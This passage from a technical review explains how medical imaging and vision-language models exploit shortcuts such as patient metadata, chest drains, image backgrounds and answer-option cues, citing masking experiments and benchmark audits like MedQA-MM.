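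Records can be a hard baseline for imaging models to beat. *A clinical decision support tool for accurate hip fracture prediction* (2026) used registry data on 3.5 million Swedes aged 50 and over to predict who would break a hip within a year, and reached an AUC of 0.89. With only 35 variables, the AUC was 0.88. Forecasting a fracture is a different task from finding one on an X-ray, but many of the same facts about a patient help with both.

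Badgeley and colleagues changed the test set to find out what their image model was relying on. They kept the 207 test images with fractures and combined them with a similar number of images without fractures, taken from patients who resembled the fracture patients more closely in each successive version.

| How the comparison patients were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
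| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Same patient facts | 0.67 |
| Same patient facts and hospital handling | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model was no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). A model that relies only on facts such as age and scanner can't separate patients who share them, just as the rule in the two-hospital example failed within each hospital. A model that detected the break in the bone would still rank the fracture patient higher. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have revealed almost none of the problem.

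The image model was weak, though. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, shrank the X-rays to 299 by 299 pixels, and reduced the network's output to ten numbers per image before fitting a simple classifier. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers, so the classifier had little chance to learn what a fracture looks like. It also had only 572 images with fractures to learn from.

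A stronger hip fracture detector, built by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, passed the same test. It first zooms in on the joint and then examines it at much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although the Adelaide data contained fewer facts to match on. So a hip model can reach 0.78 without detecting fractures, but a good one can detect them without relying on the matched facts.

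Matching and metadata-only baselines cover only recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that checks based on these attributes miss failures caused by unrecorded image properties. The largest public X-ray collections at the time of the hip study had no records of scanner settings or hospital handling, so their users could not have repeated the full test.

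### Chest drains

A radiologist uncovered the best-known treatment shortcut by looking through a model's mistakes. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on the NIH's chest X-rays. Many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

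The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

That gap may not come from a shortcut, since doctors may leave small pneumothoraces undrained and small ones are harder to see. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues, in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent* (2020), tested this more directly on 6,434 X-rays of patients lying down, by varying which groups had tubes. When the patients with pneumothorax had no tube and the comparison patients did, two established algorithms could no longer tell the groups apart. When only the patients with pneumothorax had tubes and the pneumothoraces were large, one of the algorithms reached an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.765 overall.

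A follow-up study of about half of these images makes pneumothorax size an unlikely explanation. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) report that 40% of the drained one-sided pneumothoraces and 41% of the undrained ones were narrower than a centimetre. An intermediate version of their own software still had an AUC of 0.77 for drained cases and 0.60 for undrained ones.

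They narrowed the gap by changing the training data. For the final version, experts outlined or checked the outline of every pneumothorax in the training images, so that the software had to learn where the air was as well as whether there was any. Its AUC was 0.89 on images with tubes and 0.83 on images without. They also trained it on images from more hospitals, including a few from the hospital that supplied the test images, so the outlines may not account for all of the improvement.

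Patients who already have a drain need the software least, and the untreated cases it misses can be fatal. Hospitals want software to catch cases that staff have missed or to move urgent images up the queue. At the Munich hospital where Rueckel and colleagues worked, X-rays showing a pneumothorax waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. Software that relied on drains would move treated patients to the front of the queue and make untreated patients wait longer.

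An ordinary external test could easily miss this. About three quarters of the one-sided pneumothoraces in Munich had a drain, close to the share in the NIH images, so drains would still help a model that had learned to rely on them at one hospital when it was tested at the other.

Some newer studies take precautions. *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026) used CT scans to identify which side of the chest had a pneumothorax, then excluded 22 of 136 affected sides because staff had inserted a tube in the time between the CT and the X-ray. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that older labels can count X-rays taken after treatment as positive, and repeats its main test on images in which a radiologist had outlined each pneumothorax.

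Drains can also make a model look biased against one sex. Earlier studies found that models detect pneumothorax better in men or in women, depending on the data. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the share of patients with drains differs between the sexes, and that the performance gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the data for drains. The gap therefore came largely from differences in who had been treated.

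### Race and diet from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race (Asian, Black or White). On chest X-rays, the AUCs were between 0.97 and 0.99 on new images from the same collection and between 0.91 and 0.98 on other collections.

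The researchers found no simple explanation for how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Disease may still play some part, because the AUC dropped to 0.75 when the researchers trained a network on data with equal disease rates across racial groups.

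Damaging the images didn't remove the information about race either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels and was better than chance even at 4 by 4, where an X-ray is sixteen grey squares. It was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. After a filter removed the broad shapes and left only fine detail, networks still predicted race well from images that the radiologists on the team couldn't recognise as X-rays. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole.

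None of these experiments tested a model's diagnoses. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different results for different races, but they infer this from earlier reports of unequal error rates. Their own networks predicted only race.

Networks may also infer race from other traits. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, trained networks on heart ultrasound videos and varied how much age or sex differed between racial groups. The AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. In the most extreme case, every White patient in the training data was male and every other patient was female, so a network could predict race by recognising sex. This explanation fits ultrasound better than chest X-rays, where age and sex predicted race poorly.

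Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health (2024) trained networks on knee X-rays to predict whether patients ate refried beans or drank beer, which no doctor would expect to find in the image. The AUCs were 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. The networks could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers removed one cue, such as the scanner's manufacturer or the clinic, the networks picked up others, as Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes.

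A knee X-ray doesn't show what a person eats, but diet may be linked to who the patient is and to where and when staff took the X-ray. The experiment shows that an AUC well above 0.5 is poor evidence of a biological connection. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that a network trained to detect arthritis uses the same cues.

Their warning matters especially for knee research. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies, 97% of which trained models on the collection that Hill and colleagues used. Only 27% included an external test. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, 0.87, but whether a patient has surgery depends partly on access to care.

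### Encoding an attribute and using it

A model *encodes* an attribute such as race if a simple classifier can predict the attribute from the model's embedding. It *uses* the attribute if its diagnosis would change when the traces of the attribute changed and the signs of disease stayed the same. With *x*<sub>Z</sub> for the structures that the disease causes and *x*<sub>A</sub> for the traces of the attribute, as before, a model *f* uses the attribute if, for some patients,

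f(x<sub>Z</sub>, x<sub>A</sub>) ≠ f(x<sub>Z</sub>, x′<sub>A</sub>).

Researchers can test directly whether a model relies on a metal marker by swapping the marker for another. This test is hard to run for race because nobody has isolated the traces of race in an image, so most of the evidence that models rely on race is indirect.

One approach is to test whether training for diagnosis makes a network encode race more strongly. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which networks trained to diagnose a single disease encoded race about as much as a network trained on everyday photographs. It concludes that the diagnostic networks learned to use race as a shortcut only slightly, if at all.

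Current models also encode patients' sex, age and race. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), the embeddings of RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, predicted sex with an AUC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78. For DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, the figures were 0.98, 0.85 and 0.76. The study was about privacy and did not test diagnoses, but it shows that a network can encode these attributes without medical training.

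Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, argue that diagnostic models use patient attributes such as age and sex. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and compared how often each model missed illness in different groups. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was as large as 30 percentage points. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps, with correlations from 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax to 0.82 for age and the label "no finding". One would expect this if the models used the attributes, but unequal error rates can have other causes.

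*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why such gaps are hard to interpret. The study tested 117 chest X-ray models, built on nine public image networks, at two hospitals that recorded race. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But at one hospital, 107 of the models had a significant difference in false alarms, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other hospital, 54 models had a significant difference, with a median of 6 per 100.

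Both results can be true at once because AUC depends only on ranking. If a model adds the same amount to everyone's score in one group, the order within that group doesn't change, but more healthy people in the group cross the threshold. A model that used race as a stand-in for how common a disease is would produce this pattern. So would a model that ignored race, if one group's patients were older or had more of other diseases. Neither a group's AUC nor a difference in false alarms is therefore enough to determine whether a model uses a shortcut.

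One disease can also act as a cue for another. When Cooke and colleagues edited X-rays to add one disease, current models also gave higher scores for other diseases, although the editing sometimes accidentally added a second finding.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether removing demographic information helps. Several training methods closed most of the gap between groups in Boston with little loss of AUC, but the improvement didn't carry over reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair on data from elsewhere. Choosing the model that encoded the least about an attribute led to smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one that had been fairest in Boston. This suggests that encoding an attribute is a useful warning sign, although it doesn't prove that the model uses the attribute.

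### Age and sex as valid evidence

Some reliance on age or sex is medically justified. Yang and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where sex directly affects risk, and suggest that a model should rely on an attribute as much as its true effect on the disease justifies. Removing this reliance can do harm. In their experiments, models with more equal error rates across age groups tended to have less equal calibration, meaning their predicted probabilities matched the real frequency of disease better in some groups than in others.

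Badgeley and colleagues argue that whether a model should use patient information depends on who acts on the result. A system that works alone can benefit from using the patient's age, and it matters little whether the age comes from the record or the image. A radiologist who consults the system already knows the age and may count it twice.

For example, suppose the odds of a fracture are 1 to 30 before considering the patient's age, and the age makes them four times as high. The correct odds are 4 to 30, a probability of about 12%. Suppose the software also multiplies the odds by four, but only because it has inferred the age from the image. A radiologist who treats its result as new evidence counts the age twice and arrives at 16 to 30, or about 35%.

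Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient facts as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The difference looks small, but AUC would not show if the probabilities were too high for every older patient.

Using race as evidence of disease is harder to justify than using age. Yang and colleagues note that race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through income, and that such links vary between places and over time.

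## Classifying scans with the relevant anatomy removed

Matching patients, as in the hip fracture study, can control only for facts that someone recorded. Deleting part of the image, for instance by blacking out the lungs, requires only knowing where the disease appears. If the deleted region held all the evidence, the AUC should fall to 0.5.

Some networks do rely on the relevant anatomy and fail when it is removed. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes networks that predict measurements of small brain regions from whole-brain scans, after researchers adjusted each measurement to reflect only the region itself. One network predicted the brightness of the left pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, with an R² of 0.74, meaning that it explained 74% of the variation. With the pallidum masked, R² fell to nearly zero. On many public collections of medical images, removing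 the relevant anatomy does not cause such a drop.

### Black squares and background patches

*A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) used chest X-rays from four public collections. One held 144 COVID-19 images and was the main source of positive cases for most early studies. The others were the American NIH and CheXpert collections and a set of children's X-rays from Kaggle. Maguolo and Nanni scaled each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, then blacked out a 300-by-300-pixel square in the center. The black square covers 69% of a square image and hides most of the lungs.

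AlexNet, an early image network, could still tell the COVID-19 collection from the others, with an AUC of 0.93 against the NIH images and 0.99 against each of the other two. These scores measure how well the network recognised the collection, not how well it diagnosed COVID-19. But many early studies took positive and negative images from separate collections, so a classifier in those studies could score this well by recognising the collection, even with most of the lungs hidden.

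Maguolo and Nanni then trained the network to distinguish masked COVID-19 images from images in two of the other collections, and tested it against the third. The AUC fell to 0.68 when the third collection was NIH and 0.62 when it was CheXpert. For the children's images it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how the researchers had divided the COVID-19 images. A score below 0.5 means the network tended to rank the children as more likely to have COVID-19 than the COVID-19 patients. It had learned what the two training collections looked like, and the children's X-rays resembled neither. Maguolo and Nanni recommend that every study using the COVID-19 collection also report how well a network can recognise the source of the images.

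A black square placed over the lungs may leave their edges visible. Dhar and Shamir (2021), in *Evaluation of the benchmark datasets*, went further and trained networks only on parts of images that had no medical content. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes the method, which is to cut a 20-by-20-pixel patch from the background of each image, then train and test on the patches alone. On Kvasir, a collection of endoscopy images, accuracy was 30.75%, compared with 12.5% by chance. On a collection of face photographs taken under controlled conditions, the network identified the right person from a corner patch 87.8% of the time, compared with 3.6% by chance.

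*Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, applied the method to 13 cancer datasets. It reported much higher medical scores, with accuracies of up to 93% from patches, but these are less convincing. On one collection of skin images, all four networks scored 93.42% on patches from all four corners. They would get this score if they gave every patch the same answer and 93.42% of the test images had that label.

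The researchers also report results with equal numbers of images in each class, which should rule this out. However, on a collection of bowel tissue images, one network's accuracy on corner patches was 81.36%, and its other scores were consistent with giving every patch the same label. That would have scored 50% on a balanced test set, so this one can't have been balanced. The best patch result in the same experiment was 82.9%, only 1.5 points higher. Some of the patches also contained tissue, not just background. AUC or balanced accuracy would have shown how much information the patches held.

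### Skin images without the lesion

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed diagnostic information from images of skin lesions in stages. Their networks had to recognise melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, in 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection. The researchers first blacked out the inside of each lesion, leaving its outline visible. They then covered the whole lesion with a black rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels in a 299 by 299 image to hide the lesion's size as well. At each stage they trained new networks on images altered in the same way.

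The AUC fell as the researchers removed more of each image, but even with the largest rectangle it stayed above 0.67, the score of 157 German dermatologists who had judged complete images in an earlier study. When every image was entirely black, the AUC was 0.5, so the scores didn't come from a fault in the procedure. The pattern also held when they trained on ISIC and tested on the atlas. For the lesions that the atlas rates as hardest to diagnose, hiding the lesion made almost no difference.

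The comparison with dermatologists is weaker than it looks, because the dermatologists and the networks judged different images. A standard diagnostic checklist reached an AUC of 0.917 on the atlas images, which suggests many of them are unusually clear teaching examples. Comparing networks with each other is more informative. On ISIC, networks given only maps of the features dermatologists look for, such as pigment patterns, did worse than networks given only the skin around the lesion.

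Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispute that such results show bias. They trained two networks on lesion silhouettes alone and got AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85. Melanomas tend to be large and irregular, so an image with the lesion blacked out along its outline still contains medical evidence. For comparison, they report a score of 0.774 for Bissoto and colleagues' test, which covered the lesion with a box.

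This explains the first stage of the experiment well, where the outline was visible. It explains less about the last stage, in which a square of the same size covered most lesions. Even then, the mask showed which lesions were very large, because Bissoto and colleagues used larger rectangles for lesions that didn't fit behind the square. A network trained on the black rectangles alone, without the surrounding skin, would show how much this mattered. If it did as well as the network trained on images that included the skin, the rectangles could explain the result by themselves.

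Bolelli and colleagues also tested a network trained on complete ISIC images on a private collection from Modena, where rulers and ink marks are rare. The network's AUC there was 0.80, compared with 0.97 on ISIC. So it can recognise many melanomas without those artefacts, although the drop could be due to the missing shortcuts or to differences between the patients.

### Chest X-rays and eye photographs

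*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough masking study. It used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 eye photographs from Chákṣu. It tested the X-ray networks on detecting an enlarged heart, pneumonia, pneumothorax, fluid around the lungs, and atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses its air. It tested the eye networks on detecting glaucoma, which doctors diagnose from the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

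The researchers made five versions of each collection and trained separate networks on each. One version had the complete images. Two hid the lungs or disc, one along the exact outline and one with a box around it. The other two showed only what was inside the outline or the box.

Hiding the lungs reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. For fluid around the lungs, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.93 across the versions. With the lungs boxed out, the lowest AUC was 0.74, for pneumonia. A baseline that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam scored 0.60 for pneumonia and at most 0.77 for any condition. The image networks scored higher than this baseline on every condition, so the area outside the lungs contained more information than those three facts.

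Sourget and colleagues also tested the network trained on complete X-rays on masked images. For all five conditions, it did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible, where its AUC was near or below 0.5 for three conditions. As the researchers enlarged the mask over the lungs, the biggest drop in performance for most conditions came only when the mask covered most of the image.

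Part of this difference may come from how unusual the masked images were. The network's embeddings of images without lungs had an average similarity of 0.90 to those of the complete images, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For images with only the lungs, the average was 0.76. A network that normally relies on the lungs can still fail on a mostly black image because it was never trained on one.

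The researchers used SHAP, which hides different combinations of image regions to calculate how much each region contributes to the model's output. For an enlarged heart, SHAP's maps highlighted the heart but also a pacemaker, which doesn't cause the heart to enlarge. On images without lungs, they highlighted the edges of the picture, where nothing visible explained the prediction. SHAP explains one image at a time, so it can miss a pattern spread across all the images, such as a scanner's noise.

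A radiology resident with five years of experience then read 75 of the X-rays under the different masks. In the images with the lungs hidden, the resident found two of the 35 cases of the five conditions. One was an enlarged heart, which remains visible when the mask follows the outline of the lungs. The resident also found complete images hard to read without knowing the direction of the beam, so the lack of that information, as well as the hidden anatomy, contributed to some of the misses.

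The results for glaucoma looked much more like those of a network that uses the right evidence.

| What the network could see | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Complete photograph | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a box around the disc | 0.44 |
| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a box around the disc | 0.64 |

Without the disc, the networks performed close to chance. But the disc can also supply a shortcut. Doctors compare the disc with the cup, a hollow inside it, and the size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Sourget and colleagues tested whether size affected the predictions by enlarging the masks for only the healthy or only the glaucoma images. For the network that saw only the disc, the smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0.

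This shows that the network responds to the size of the visible area. It doesn't prove that the network trained on complete photographs does the same, since those have no mask around the disc. But the SHAP maps for complete photographs highlighted the image borders as well as the disc, and the borders differed between the three cameras, so the researchers could not rule out a shortcut. The result is also less reassuring because the score on complete photographs was only 0.68, which leaves little success to explain.

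### Other explanations for a high score

The outline of a mask can reveal the diagnosis in chest X-rays, as it can in skin images. An enlarged heart pushes into the space the lungs normally fill, so a mask that follows the lungs also traces the heart. A box hides the outline but can still vary in size and position from patient to patient. Maguolo and Nanni's square avoided most of this problem because it was the same size and in the centre of every image. When a fixed mask isn't practical, a network trained on the masks alone can measure how much they reveal about the diagnosis.

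Disease may also leave real signs outside the deleted region. Fluid around a lung can lie partly outside the lung's outline, and Sourget and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks detected glaucoma well without the optic disc. Enlarging the mask or asking a doctor to read the masked images helps to test this explanation. The resident got two of 35 findings correct, so obvious signs are unlikely. There could still be subtle ones, because networks can find information that radiologists don't see, as the experiments on predicting race showed.

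An external test can help here if the new images have the same mask, since signs of disease should carry over to another hospital better than most traces of a scanner. Sourget and colleagues instead ran their external test on complete NIH images. The networks trained with the lungs boxed out had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.58, and those trained on complete images had 0.56 to 0.72. The low scores fit a shortcut specific to PadChest, but the networks trained on masked images also hadn't been trained on any complete X-rays. Even with matching masks, a good external result wouldn't prove that the networks relied on signs of disease, because pacemakers and chest drains are found at every hospital.

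When no part of the image is clearly irrelevant, researchers can alter the whole image instead. In *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms*, Erukude (2024) accepts that a background may provide useful context as well as bias. One of his methods cuts each image into tiles and shuffles them, which breaks up objects but preserves the fine noise inside each tile. If a network still classifies the shuffled images well, it may be relying on that noise, although shuffling would also preserve the texture of diseased tissue.

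A network retrained on masked scans may use cues that the original ignored, while the original may make errors because the black area is unfamiliar. To account for the original's unfamiliarity with masking, researchers can also cover a random area of the same size and compare the loss of accuracy. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) did this with several image collections, covering an eighth of each image. In all but one combination of collection and network, covering the areas most relevant to the task reduced accuracy more than covering random ones.

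Comparing two networks under the same mask also helps, because the black area is present in both networks' inputs. *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery* (Haynes, Johnston and Elyan, 2024) compared COVID-19 classifiers pretrained on everyday photographs with classifiers pretrained on chest X-rays. Those pretrained on X-rays depended less on areas outside the lungs and lost less accuracy on new datasets. How much a network relies on the background therefore depends on its pretraining as well as on the dataset.

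Masking is least useful when the shortcut and the disease occupy the same pixels. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* found signs of this overlap in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides. A mask over the tissue would remove both, and the network's failure would look like proof that it had been using the disease. Testing for a shortcut in the same region as the disease means changing the suspected feature while leaving the disease unchanged, for example by enlarging an optic disc and its cup in the same proportion.

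## How benchmark questions give away their answers

Masking an image can reveal only shortcuts in the image. With a vision-language model, the question and its options can also contain answer cues, which are features that point to the right answer. A model can use these cues even if it has never seen the item before. Leakage, by contrast, helps a model only if the item or a near copy was in its training data. A text-only control, which gives the model the question without the image, measures the combined effect of cues and leakage.

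### Blind baselines

Researchers first found this problem in questions about everyday photographs. People wrote the questions for VQA, a widely used dataset, while looking at the photographs, so they seldom asked about a clock tower unless they could see one. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) report in *Making the V in VQA Matter* that "tennis" is the correct answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" scores 87%.

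A blind baseline, a model that receives only the questions, scored 48.21%. The winner of that year's VQA competition, which also received the photographs, scored 60.36%.

Models that receive the image may still make little use of it. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) examined 263 questions that each appeared with at least 25 photographs. For 56% of these questions, a standard model gave the same answer for at least half of the photographs. The repeated answer was often correct. For example, the answer to "What covers the ground?" was always snow, because people asked the question only about snowy scenes.

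To make questions harder to answer without the image, Goyal and colleagues had workers look for a second, similar photograph that changed the answer to each question. A model that sees only the question must get at least one of each pair wrong. The question-only model's score fell to 41.40%. It didn't fall further partly because the workers found no suitable second photograph for 22% of the questions.

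Language researchers found the same fault in tests of inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." People often wrote contradictions by adding "not", so a model can guess the label from that word. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that, on six of ten datasets, a model given only the second sentence did significantly better than one that always chose the most common label. Researchers still use this control, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

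### Cues in medical questions

The simplest cue is a default answer that is often correct. *Slake lite*, a partial copy of the radiology collection SLAKE, includes the question "Does the picture contain lung?", and the answer is yes. If question writers mostly ask about organs that are in the picture, a model can do well on such questions by always answering yes. Open questions have default answers too. *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "What disease is shown on the right lung?", which a small version of MedGemma answered with "pneumonia" whether or not it had the image.

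Some questions name a structure or finding that determines the answer. One example is "Where does the left renal vein connect to?" In nearly everyone it connects to the inferior vena cava, the large vein that carries blood from the lower body to the heart, so a model that knows anatomy can usually answer without the image. A question about which side of the chest the fluid is on also reveals that there is fluid.

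A clinical history can greatly narrow the options. One item that Wang and colleagues examined describes a 62-year-old woman with a headache, ringing in her right ear and a palsy of a nerve that moves her right eye, a month after a minor head injury. Two of the five options are types of carotid-cavernous fistula, an abnormal connection between an artery and the veins behind the eye. The others are a tumour, an inflammatory mass and an infection of the eye socket. The history makes a fistula likely, and the injury favours type A, which is correct. Even so, a model that also had the images chose the other type.

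The correct option is sometimes longer or more specific than the others, because the question writer has to make it precisely true but can leave the wrong ones vague. In an invented example, the options are "asthma", "pneumonia", "heart failure" and "pulmonary embolism with infarction of the right lower lobe".

The answer options for a real question about a 14-year-old girl with pain in the lower left abdomen contain two clues. The correct answer, "Isolated torsion of the left fallopian tube", is the only option that mentions the left side. Anyone who has read the history can also rule out "Acute appendicitis (for right-sided disease)". Implausible options make it easier to guess correctly, and ruling out two of five raises the chance from 20% to 33%.

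A language model that writes thousands of questions may repeat certain phrasings or make its wrong options in the same few ways, and a second model can learn these patterns from the training questions. The source material also limits what the questions are about. The ReXVQA questions came from radiology reports, so they could cover only what a radiologist had thought worth mentioning.

A model can copy the answer from a question's source text, such as a figure's caption, if the testing software sends that text along with the image. For example, one question in *PMC VQA 2*, a dataset of questions about figures, asks which colour marks the Golgi complexes, a part of the cell. The answer, red, is in the caption stored with the figure.

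### The MedQA-MM audit

Wang and colleagues measured how much these cues matter in six collections of medical image questions, totaling 7,706 items. The collections are AMBOSS, a question bank; the case quizzes of the medical journals *JAMA* and *NEJM*; and the research benchmarks MedThinkVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and the health and medicine part of MMMU. They ran 13 configurations of openly available MedGemma and Qwen models on four versions of every item.

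| What the model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

A random guess would be right about 22% of the time, so the models kept nearly four fifths of their margin over chance without images. A score of 62.63% with images is weak evidence that the models can read them when 53.96% is possible without them, though the models may still have used the images when they had them.

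Wang and colleagues also trained a small language model to guess the answer using only the options, the name of the dataset and simple measurements such as the length of each option. It was right on 38.12% of 3,743 items that it had not trained on. On MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20%, it was right 57.78% of the time, so the options in that benchmark have a recognisable style.

To test whether ordinary models use such cues, the researchers had GPT-5.4 edit the answer options to remove one cue while keeping the image, the correct answer and the medical meaning the same. Then they ran 17 model configurations 20 times on the original and edited versions.

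| Cue | Edited items | Change in accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Wrong options use absolute wording, such as "only" or "never" | 101 | −3.50 points |
| Only the correct option has spatial or similar wording, such as a location or a source | 101 | −4.77 points |

An edit can also make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. For the length repair, the researchers lengthened one or two wrong options and checked which answers the models switched to. The models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. We would expect this if the models favor longer options, although a longer option may also sound more plausible.

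The researchers therefore tried the reverse, shortening the correct option and leaving the wrong ones alone. After this change, the accuracy of models shown only the options fell by 6.79 points. In 21 cases where the text stayed the same, accuracy changed by only 0.27 points. Medical experts reviewed 150 of the repairs across the three types, judged 142 valid, and had minor concerns about the other eight.

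These effects are real but explain little of the text-only score. The 306 items in the length test are 4% of the collection, so repairing them would lower the overall score by about 0.3 points. The correct option is the single longest in 21.6% of all items, and even if the effect were as large in every one of them, removing it would lower the score by about 1.4 points. Larger models tended to depend less on length. In the length test, GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error, while a small Qwen model lost 10.7. Most of the text-only score must come from applying medical knowledge to the question, or from leakage.

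A text-only control also misses cues printed on the image. Wang and colleagues found 65 cases in which visible text revealed or strongly suggested the answer. One question asks what foreign object is visible in an abdominal X-ray. The answer is a filter in the inferior vena cava, and the image shows the filter's brand name. Arrows and circles were far more common, but removing them from 200 items changed the average accuracy of each model family by less than two points.

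### A subset with scores below chance

Wang and colleagues also built MedQA-MM, a benchmark of 1,000 items, from 4,432 candidates in the three research benchmarks. They assessed how difficult each candidate was and how much it depended on the image, and repaired or removed items with cues to the answer. Text-only accuracy on the final set is 5.21%, and options-only accuracy is 12.33%.

Both scores are far below chance, which is between 20% and 26% in the three source benchmarks. Random guessing on 1,000 five-option questions would almost always give a score between 17% and 23%. Replies without a usable answer count as wrong, but only about 2% of replies in the main audit were of this kind. To score 5.21%, models must be choosing wrong options systematically.

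The way the researchers selected the items probably explains this. Removing cues should bring a text-only score down to chance, but can't by itself push it much lower. Suppose, though, that a benchmark's developers run a model without images and delete every item it gets right. That model would then score 0% on the remaining items, even if it had been guessing and the questions had never contained a cue. Other models that tend to choose the same answers would also do badly. The remaining items would more often be ones whose text points to a wrong answer, such as a typical history of a common disease in a patient who has a rare one. Wang and colleagues don't give the thresholds they used, so the size of this effect is unknown.

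With the image, question and options, models scored 26.59%, which is at most seven points above chance. The 21-point gain over their score without the image therefore overstates how useful the images were. Models scored slightly higher, 28.47%, with only the image and options. A language model judged that the question text had overridden the evidence in the image in 32 of 300 sampled wrong answers.

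Selecting difficult items can also increase the share of faulty items in the benchmark. Experts who reviewed a separate group of 70 wrong answers attributed 29 mainly to faulty items or data. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as "shortcut-mitigated" and do not claim it is free of shortcuts.

### Text-only scores on three radiology benchmarks

Butsanets and colleagues tried to avoid cues in the questions for their benchmark, RadImageNet-VQA. Its 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images follow templates such as "What condition is affecting the knee?" In multiple-choice questions about disease, the wrong options are diseases of the same body part, and "no pathology seen" is always among the choices.

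Researchers ran several vision-language models without images on their own new benchmark and on two older ones, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. On open questions, the models scored between 11.5% and 33% on the older benchmarks and between 2% and 10% on the new one. On the new benchmark's multiple-choice questions, they scored about 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Without an image, the small MedGemma model almost always chose "no pathology seen", so it did very well on normal cases and very badly on abnormal ones.

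Butsanets and colleagues left the yes-or-no questions out of their text-only test, so their results don't fully support their conclusion that the dataset is "free from linguistic shortcuts". In the benchmark, 71.9% of the images are abnormal, so a model that always answered yes to "Is this image abnormal?" would be right about 72% of the time. Only one of the twelve models that the researchers tested with the images did better, with 74.4%. GPT-5 scored 27.5%, about the same as always answering no.

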